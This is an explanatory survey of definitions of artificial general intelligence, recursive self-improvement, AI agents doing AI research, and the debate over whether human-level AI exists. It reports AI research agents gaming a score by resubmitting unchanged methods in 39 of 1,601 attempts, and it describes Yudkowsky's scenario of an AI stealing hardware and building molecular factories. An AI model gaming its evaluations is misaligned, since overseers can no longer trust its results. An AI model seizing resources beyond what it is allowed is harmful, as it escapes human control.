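In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws finer distinctions among programs that modify themselves. Some change without getting better, such as viruses that rewrite their own code to avoid detection. Others improve by tuning their settings but keep the same basic algorithm. A recursively self-improving system also "gets better at getting better". Buying more memory doesn't count as recursive self-improvement, since it leaves the system no better at improving itself, but inventing a faster kind of memory might.

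The capacity for self-improvement can't serve as a complete definition of general intelligence. Yampolskiy himself notes that a change that helps general-purpose software in one area may harm it in another. If a system rewrites itself and becomes better at law but worse at medicine, deciding whether it has improved requires a measure of its overall ability, such as the IQ tests for machines that Yampolskiy suggested. Defining intelligence as the capacity to improve one's own intelligence is therefore circular, because intelligence has to be measured before anyone can tell whether it has improved.

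Self-improvement could still be a necessary condition for general intelligence. But if that meant directly modifying the mechanisms one thinks with, no human would qualify, and humans are the one example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts. A nurse can learn Portuguese, take up carpentry and retrain as a pilot without being able to edit neurons directly. Requiring only that a system learn would include humans, but most functional definitions already imply that requirement.

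Self-improvement is also not sufficient for general intelligence. Yampolskiy considers running an optimising compiler, a program that makes human-written code run faster, on its own code. He guessed that the first pass might make the compiler 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and that after a few more passes it would gain nothing. The faster compiler runs the next pass, so some of the gain speeds up further improvement, but the program still can't do anything except compile.

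A third case is a general system whose owners prevent it from changing itself. Suppose a company makes two copies of a system that can learn any office job, and locks the parameters of one. If the locked copy can still learn a new job by taking notes, the two may do equally good work for years, and it would be strange to call only the unlocked one general. Improving oneself takes ability, access and a reason to do it. The locked copy lacks access, and the machine in Good's science fiction story lacked a reason. A definition of general intelligence should concern only the ability to improve oneself.

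The ability to improve itself seems to follow from a system's general intelligence, at least in a modest form. People do AI research, so a system that can learn whatever people can learn should be able to do it too. But a system that only matches people at AI research is one more researcher in a field where thousands of people have taken decades to get this far. How much faster the work would go depends on how many copies can run, how well they divide the work, and how hard the remaining problems are.

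*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts a system as recursively self-improving whether it edits its own files or builds an entirely new AI. Yampolskiy had noticed that the distinction between modifying a system and building a new one is hard to maintain, because a system that keeps rewriting itself may eventually replace most of its original code. Under the broader usage, a system with locked parameters could still take part in recursive self-improvement by designing its successor. Self-improvement is therefore best treated as a separate ability that a general system would probably have and might or might not use. OpenAI already rates it separately, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside Astra, falls below the High tier.

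### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow did not address the size of the gains. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) made this its central problem, under the name "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A mind can work on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it think more effectively. The returns are the extra thinking it gains, which it can then reinvest. The philosopher David Chalmers had stated a similar condition, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

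Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. After ten generations, a thousand neutrons become about one if *k* is 0.5 and about a million if *k* is 2.

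On 2 December, Fermi had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches and announced that the reaction would now sustain itself. The pile's *k* was 1.0006, so the number of neutrons took more than 1,100 generations to double. The count doubled every two minutes and had grown about 16,000-fold when he shut the reaction down after twenty-eight minutes.

It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. The prompt neutrons, which atoms release as they split, gave a *k* of only 0.9946, so the reaction would have died out without the late ones. If *k* had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on both the size of each return and how long it takes. For an AI, waiting for somebody to build a new chip factory would be like waiting for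 the delayed neutrons, while rewriting its own software in an afternoon would be more like a prompt return.

In one of Yudkowsky's three cases, *k* is below one and the result is an "intelligence fizzle". On this view, most interesting problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance. Suppose the return on work is its logarithm in base 2, so that a million units of work return about 20. Adding those 20 units to the million and trying again raises the return by less than 0.0001. An AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would also achieve less than he did, because people have already made the easier discoveries, and millions of copies would achieve only slightly more than one. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names François Chollet among the critics who expect diminishing returns, or other basic constraints,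 to prevent an intelligence explosion.

Baum had made a version of this argument in 2006, saying that finding the software for intelligence was NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Yudkowsky answered that small improvements to a solution to such a problem don't add up, because fixing one part breaks another. If finding intelligence were such a problem, evolution would have needed exponentially more generations for each equal step towards human intelligence, and he saw no sign of this in our ancestors' history. He conceded that evolution might have been finding easy gains in a poor design and that an AI could run into the hard problems later, but he thought it would first make an enormous leap.

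When *k* is slightly above one, the result is an "intelligence combustion". Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed that the account was fair. The world economy is full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries, and for decades it has grown exponentially without exploding. On this view, a single AI would contribute little compared with more than seven billion humans, so most of the advances that improve it would come from outside it. If a company's AI produces 1% of the advances that the company relies on, doubling the AI's output adds only another 1%. Hanson expected AI to speed up growth a great deal, with the world economy eventually doubling in between a month and a year. But the change would be gradual and spread across the economy, and people would have some chance to react.

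The third case, an "intelligence explosion", requires a *k* far above one for returns that arrive quickly. People have never been able to reinvest the gains from agriculture or science in larger brains or faster neurons, and Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could reinvest its gains in the equivalent improvements should grow much faster than human civilisation has. The first system to achieve sustained returns might rewrite its software and buy or steal much more hardware. It might then be clever enough to design proteins, order them from a laboratory by email and use them to build molecular factories.

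He did not offer the reactor as evidence for this, and he pointed out that uranium bricks never try to push the control rod back out. The comparison helps mainly by separating questions that Good had run together. It also shows that the theory lacks an agreed unit for ability. Physicists can count neutrons, but without such a unit researchers can calculate *k* only for something like a compiler's speed (0.15, if a 20% gain leads to a 3% gain) and not for a mind.

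Fermi calculated that his nuclear pile would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers. The 57th layer was made of ordinary bricks, but it made the pile large enough to sustain a chain reaction. Similarly, the same AI might soon stop improving itself on a laptop but improve rapidly in a large data centre. If so, *k* describes an AI together with its hardware, its suppliers and the people who work with it, so it is unsuitable for defining the AI itself.

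### Growth in complexity and hypercomputation

Two other definitions of self-improvement are exact enough to support proofs, and the proofs seem to rule out an intelligence explosion. Matt Mahoney, who had proposed testing AI by text compression, measured a self-improving program's progress by the growth of its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce it. Suppose a program rewrites itself repeatedly with no information from outside. The original program and an instruction to stop after a trillion rewrites are enough to reproduce the trillionth version. Writing down the number one trillion takes about 40 bits, as much as a five-letter word stored as text. A trillion rewrites can therefore add little more than 40 bits of complexity.

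The logician Selmer Bringsjord set the requirement at hypercomputation, the ability to solve problems that no Turing machine can solve. One such problem is to determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. An ordinary computer can't do this no matter how it rewrites itself, and Bringsjord argues that it can't create a machine that can.

Yudkowsky answered that both results prove limits on the wrong thing. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, illustrates the problem with Mahoney's measure. It began with the rules of chess and a method of learning, played against itself, and overtook the best existing chess program within hours. Its trained network contained many millions of numbers, but a fairly short program could regenerate them by repeating the training with the same random choices. So its complexity hardly grew, even though its chess went from hopeless to superhuman. By contrast,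 a program that stored the results of a million coin tosses would gain about a million bits of complexity but no skill.

Mahoney's limit does apply to facts about the outside world. A program that receives no outside information can't work out tomorrow's weather by rewriting itself. But the limit doesn't restrict an AI that runs experiments or reads the news, because that AI takes in new information.

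Bringsjord's condition excludes too much. A machine that did a century of medical research in a week would count as an intelligence explosion by ordinary standards, even if a Turing machine could do the same calculations given enough time. The definitions are precise, but what they measure can stay the same while a machine becomes far better at achieving goals.

### AI systems doing AI research

AI systems now do a substantial amount of the work of building new ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, coding agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their combined running time was less than the time people worked. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

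People still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI warns that the hardest tasks to automate will increasingly determine the pace. For example, if a ten-day project consists of six days of writing code and running experiments and four days of deciding what to do, agents that do the first part ten times faster reduce the total to 4.6 days, which is only about twice as fast.

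Outsiders have trouble checking how much faster research is going. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the question inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

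Controlled experiments show more clearly what the systems can do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's false belief. The agents all ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours and read the other agents' results.

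A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance. If a model resists 40% of attempts to trick it into breaking its rules, and training raises this to 70%, the method has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks so that failing to improve on any one made the total zero. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. On all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

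Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years in the field, to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method did better than the best human one. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. They acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

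This is weak self-improvement, and it fits Yudkowsky's original description fairly closely. The improver, Claude Opus 4.8, stayed the same throughout, while the content, a collection of methods, scores and notes, grew much like a small culture. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though each condition was run only once.

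Another experiment came closer to strong self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before it had received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than fifty sets of training data and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, using only about 2,400 examples. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. So a model can help train a more capable successor. The training made Opus better behaved, but strong self-improvement would require Opus to become better at research and to go on to train a model itself, and it did neither.

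The agents also had a score that showed within the hour whether an idea had worked, which most research lacks. Even then, Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a better result by chance. Without such a score, a researcher has to judge which ideas are worth trying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgement in AI models with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. An AI system wrote the proposals, and ten human researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The models had to predict which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

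Baig and colleagues estimated that an experienced researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did reliably better than chance. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals was reversed. The human judgments are also an unreliable standard. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion, and the benchmark keeps only pairs that a rater felt strongly about. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which may be too little to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals to find out which were better, so the test measures only agreement with experts.

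*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares research proposals written by AI models with papers that people published in 2026. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas. They found the same general tasks and methods as the human papers but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on their chance of success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which counts against the idea that the models had found opportunities people missed.

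These weaknesses limit how much a single AI can improve itself, but a company can still form a loop of improvement. OpenAI's agents help its researchers build a better model, which then powers better agents. Yampolskiy would call this indirect recursive improvement, because people remain part of it. If we treat the whole company as the improver, some of the gains return to it, so the loop is strong self-improvement in Yudkowsky's original sense. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight while they remain uncertain about alignment.

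Nobody has published a value of *k* for such a loop. The 3.1 agent-workdays measure how long the agents ran, not whether their work was useful. To estimate *k*, a company would have to work out how much of its next model's improvement came from the previous model's help, and then whether that improvement produced an equal or larger one in the model after it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, which would supply part of the estimate. The rest is harder to work out because OpenAI's computing power grew over the same months as its use of agents, and either could explain why its researchers ran more experiments.

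## Definitions that compare machines with people

Nobody can calculate a machine's universal intelligence, or its optimisation power across every domain, so neither definition can be used to decide whether a particular machine has general intelligence. Muehlhauser accepted efficient cross-domain optimisation as his working definition, but in his 2013 post for MIRI he admitted that general intelligence was hard to turn into something observable. He therefore listed four tests that a machine could pass or fail. All four measure machines against people, which Yudkowsky had wanted to avoid, but they need no formula and can be run with existing judges, kitchens, universities and employers.

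Muehlhauser listed four tests of general intelligence in what he thought was increasing order of difficulty: holding a conversation, making coffee, earning a degree and doing a job. AI progress since then has not followed that order.

### The four tests and their results

In 1950, the computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge converses by text with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Muehlhauser chose the stricter conditions he expected for a $100,000 prize that Hugh Loebner had offered since 1990. A program would have to interpret sounds and images as well as text, and convince half the judges in 30 minutes of free conversation that it was human.

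Erika Johnson of the University of California reports that in a Turing test in March 2025, judges identified the language model GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the real people as human. That is well above Loebner's half, although the conversations were far shorter than 30 minutes and used only text. Judges may also be easier to fool than one would expect. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite Eugene Goostman, an earlier chatbot that reportedly passed by exploiting superficial cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could excuse its odd answers.

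The coffee test comes from a 2007 prediction by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak that no robot would ever make coffee in a house it had never seen. The robot has to identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in the cupboard. The nearest recent evidence is *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

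The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. The models did much worse at housework. Across all of them, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. In one task, a small part of the coffee test, the robot had to pour water from a kettle through a dripper and spill no more than 5%. Even a perfect score would not show that a robot could search the cupboards and work out how to use the coffee machine, which are the parts of the test that require general intelligence.

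Results on physical robots are improving quickly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 79 on the firm's test with robot arms, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 75. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across five robotics benchmarks, the share of tasks on which the best system succeeds at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, still describes robots as slow and most tasks on real robots as unsolved. The coffee test therefore remains open, but robots may pass it soon.

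The third test requires a robot to enrol at a human university, take classes as people do and graduate. AI systems have gone furthest with the academic part. Johnson describes systems that perform at gold-medal level in olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields. The AGI Society lists a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects. But a degree also involves laboratory work, group projects and remembering first-year material in the third year, and exam scores give little information about these.

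Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI research, proposed the fourth test, in which machines must be able to do the jobs people do. He later required only that machines be able to automate economically important jobs, whether or not employers used the machines, because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. Muehlhauser imagined an official list of jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for American lorry drivers. He thought this a bit unfair, since probably no one could pass every exam on a long list. But an unusually skilled person might pass nearly any one of them after a lifetime of training, and a machine that never slept and forgot almost nothing could train much faster.

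AI systems do not pass this test yet. The AGI Society gives GPT-6 Astra 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) describes AutomationBench as closer to real office work. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that the model can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only about 70 minutes at 80%. Few employers would accept even an 80% success rate from an accountant. Huxiu also describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, during which the AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately.

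Nilsson's test concerns what machines could do, so hiring data is only indirect evidence about whether they pass it. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff, but companies may take years to reorganise around a capability they already have.

Muehlhauser leaned towards Nilsson's test. He gave no reason, but a long list of jobs tests many more abilities than one conversation or one kitchen, so a trick that works for a single task is less likely to be enough. He had warned that machines came to play chess and drive cars by methods that earlier experts had not expected. Household robots are a more recent example. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of chores recalls assuming that a robot would need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter.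 Robots at the company Physical Intelligence managed with cameras alone, by learning from demonstrations in which a person steered the robot through the task. A robot that learned each chore from hundreds of demonstrations might still be unable to do a chore nobody had demonstrated, just as Deep Blue could only play chess.

### Superintelligence and levels of AGI

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) extends the comparison beyond parity, defining a superintelligence as a mind that greatly outperforms people at cognitive work in "virtually all domains of interest". Chess programs don't qualify, because they greatly exceed humans in only one domain. A machine slightly better than people at everything wouldn't qualify either. "Greatly", "virtually all" and "of interest" are vague, but this probably matters less than similar vagueness in a definition of AGI. A machine near the human level could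 qualify as AGI under one choice of domains and fail under another, while a machine far above people almost everywhere would clearly be superintelligent under any choice.

Bostrom's definition combines how well a machine performs with how many domains it covers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that the two are independent. He argued that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely form a sentence.

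Google DeepMind had already made a grid out of the two dimensions. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and their colleagues ranked performance by comparison with people who have the relevant skill, so that translators, for example, would be the comparison for translation. They applied the same levels to narrow and general systems:

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples in 2023 | General examples in 2023 |
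|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

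A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Suppose there are ten tasks, and a system beats 95% of skilled adults at four of them, 60% at another three and 20% at the rest. It reaches the median on seven tasks, so it is a Competent AGI, but it reaches the 90th percentile on only four, which is too few for an Expert AGI. Physical tasks do not count. As in Nilsson's amended test, a system only has to be able to do the tasks, even if nobody uses it for them.

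Morris and her colleagues rated autonomy separately from capability, on a scale that runs from a tool to an independent agent. A Competent AGI might therefore only answer questions. This seems better than making autonomy part of the definition, since even a system with little ability can be left to run by itself.

They did not list the tasks, though, and "most" means little without a list. Someone who lists essay questions will assign a system a different level from someone who lists week-long projects. 吴 reports that Google DeepMind now also divides AGI into ten cognitive dimensions for evaluation, which would be a step towards such a list.

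### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. It lists the abilities this covers, drawing them from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups many narrow skills under a smaller number of broad abilities. Psychologists developed this classification over decades by studying which mental test scores rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues used ten of the broad abilities, gave each 10% of the total score, and estimated scores for two models.

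| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
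| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new experiences | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each figure is a sum of smaller scores. GPT-5 earned its 7% for reasoning with 2 of 2 points for deduction, 2 of 4 for induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples), 2 of 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 of 1 for planning and 0 of 1 for adaptation. In the adaptation task, the solver must infer a hidden card-sorting rule from being told only whether each attempt was right. The scores for the ten abilities add up to 57% (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3).

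The zeros for storage refer to things people do without effort, such as recalling the name of someone they met yesterday or how a friend's draft novel ended. Both models also scored zero on the part of retrieval that covers hallucination, or confidently making things up. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is more than a year old and does not describe current systems.

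Hendrycks and colleagues distinguished AGI from several ideas that people often confuse with it. "Replacement AI" performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. This is much closer to Nilsson's test than their definition of AGI is. "Recursive AI" can carry out all of AI research without human help. They also distinguished AGI from superintelligence, a concept they took from Bostrom. Some of these could arrive before AGI, so a machine might be dangerous or put many people out of work even if its AGI score is well below 100%.

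### Objections to the psychological tests

People who are good at repeating a list of digits backwards tend to do well at other mental tasks too, so psychologists can use this short test to learn about abilities it doesn't test. But a program of a few lines can reverse a million digits and do nothing else, so tests that work for people may reveal very little about machines. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the dispute over whether language models have general intelligence has divided along the same lines as the older dispute among psychologists over *g*.

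Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they test each ability directly and don't infer one from another. But those tests don't show whether a machine with full marks would also be competent at things not on the list, which is what people usually want to know. Inferring this for humans relies on correlations between abilities, which researchers would have to establish again for machines.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits several definitions of AGI, credits the psychological approach with fixing its ten domains in advance, so that nobody can declare success after seeing which ones a system is good at. But the definition measures breadth by coverage of different domains and does not require a system to cope with new conditions within them. It also does not specify whether a system that performs only when prompted should pass.

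Companies may also train their models on the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing the questions and adding similar ones, and they define each ability by describing the task instead of listing a fixed set of questions. Graders therefore have to use their own judgement, so two graders may give the same model different totals.

Averaging can also hide a serious weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and nothing on long-term storage. The speed earns it 9 points, but he doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they advised people to report all ten scores. Since their definition of AGI requires a total of 100%, a system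 with a zero anywhere fails, and the average can mislead people only about how far a system is from AGI.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the simple average. The best-known average that penalises gaps is the geometric mean, which here means multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root. GPT-5 would then score 0, because one of its scores is 0. But a machine with full marks on the nine other abilities would go from 0 to 63% if its storage score rose from 0 to 1%. Reporting the ten scores separately avoids the distortions of both averages but does not give a single overall score.

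It is also unclear what should count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "contortion" when a model makes up for poor storage by rereading a very long record of its work, or for poor recall by searching a database. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and breaks down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. But people keep diaries and look things up, and by a functional definition it shouldn't matter where the information is stored. Their argument is stronger as an empirical one. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra invents useful notation for an unfamiliar task and then loses it, so nothing accumulates from one task to the next. If a machine could do with notes everything a person does with memory, there would be little reason to give it a lower score.

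In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart argued that definitions of AGI are presented as technical but depend on contestable social and political choices about which abilities matter, and they wanted more people to take part in those choices. Such choices appear in the ten abilities used by Hendrycks and colleagues. Speed has as much weight as mathematics, while comforting a patient or settling a quarrel has no category of its own. They answer that social skill is spread across several abilities, such as recognising emotions in faces and understanding what others believe. They exclude physical skill because they want to measure the mind, so their definition leaves out much of what a nurse or a plumber knows how to do.

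GPT-5's score depends on how the abilities are weighted. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20% and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40% equally, it would score 74%. If the three kinds of memory together counted for half and the others shared the rest, it would score 48%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. Because they published every part of the score, anyone who disagrees can recalculate it, which isn't possible with a bare announcement that AGI has arrived. Definitions of health and poverty also contain value judgements and are still useful.

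In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) object to comparing AI with any single person. They regard human intelligence as social, embodied and collective, so surpassing one isolated adult would not amount to surpassing human intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues chose an individual as the comparison to avoid requiring the combined knowledge of every educated person. Both comparisons make sense, but they set very different standards, and "human-level" could refer to either.

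### Whether human-level AI already exists

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They concluded that current language models already have general intelligence. Researchers at Microsoft had made a weaker claim in 2023, that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence. The new argument was mainly that we should hold machines to the same standards as people. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the four began with an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They then pointed out that no individual can do every task, that even experts make mistakes in their own subjects, and that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do,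 without examining their brains.

Johnson describes three tiers of evidence that they used instead of a single test. The first includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes olympiad medals, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. They thought language models had reached both tiers. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, but they did not require it for general intelligence because almost no human meets it.

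AI has since also made progress on the third tier. The AGI Society reports that in September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model generated the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. The society adds that a result achieved by several systems together is not evidence about any single system, so Astra should not be credited with finding the proof.

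Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that high scores on known tasks are not general intelligence. They argued that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that recent writers had weakened the definition, partly for commercial reasons. They are right that Legg and Hutter, and also Goertzel, stressed a wide range of environments, but the meaning was never as settled as they suggest. In 1997, Gubrud defined advanced AGI partly by whether it could replace people in industry and war, so defining AGI by the human work it can replace is at least as old as the definition Quattrociocchi and colleagues want to restore.

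They also argued that behaviour alone is weak evidence, because very different processes can produce it. Psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and they succeeded even with new ones, but nobody concluded that the pigeons reasoned abstractly. In another experiment, language models often agreed with people about how reliable a news source was. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even if the question mentioned the uncertainty.

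The paper's second example supports a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. Unwarranted confidence is a difference in behaviour, so a better behavioural test would reveal it without anyone examining the mechanism. Legg and Hutter, whose definition Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, said explicitly that they did not care how a successful machine worked.

In comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that the right outputs don't guarantee intelligence, and that how a machine produces them is relevant evidence. A large enough table of stored replies, which he knew would be larger than the visible universe, could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. When a person answers well, we already know that a human brain produced the answer, so he thinks it reasonable to require more evidence from a language model than from a person. This is probably the best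 answer to the argument from consistency. It is less persuasive to anyone who wants to know what a machine can do, since a table that answered everything would be as useful and as dangerous as an intelligent machine.

Commenters also disagree about whether general intelligence requires a system to form its own goals. The *Nature* comment compares language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even though it spoke only when asked a question. Will Conner, another commenter, found it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in response to new situations and pursuing them adaptively. On that view, a system that only answers questions is not generally intelligent. The disagreement is mostly about the definition, and Morris and her colleagues had avoided it by rating autonomy separately. It also matters less in practice now, because a system playing ARC-AGI-3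 has to discover the goal of each game for itself.

The four authors called the demand for a body a human-centred bias, and pointed out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story noticed that their own definition was human-centred, since it covered almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, then a machine that can't load a dishwasher falls short of the definition in that respect. They would have done better to argue that motor control is not cognitive. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that AGI once included physical activities such as making coffee or fixing a car, and that most of the field moved to narrower definitions as robotics fell behind.

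People also disagree about whether intelligence requires learning efficiently. The four authors argued that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a standard plays just as well as one who needed a single year. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet and would learn better than people do from far less data. Both sides agree about what the models can do and how much text they read, but disagree about whether intelligence is skill or the ability to acquire it efficiently. Legg and Hutter's measure differs from Chollet's on the same point.

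The claims about GPT-6 Astra in September followed a similar pattern. Siegler (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Gary Marcus, a critic of the *Nature* comment, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model looked like a genuine advance but that its success on ARC-AGI did not prove it was AGI. He referred people to ten tasks he had chosen with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, of which a system should manage at least eight.

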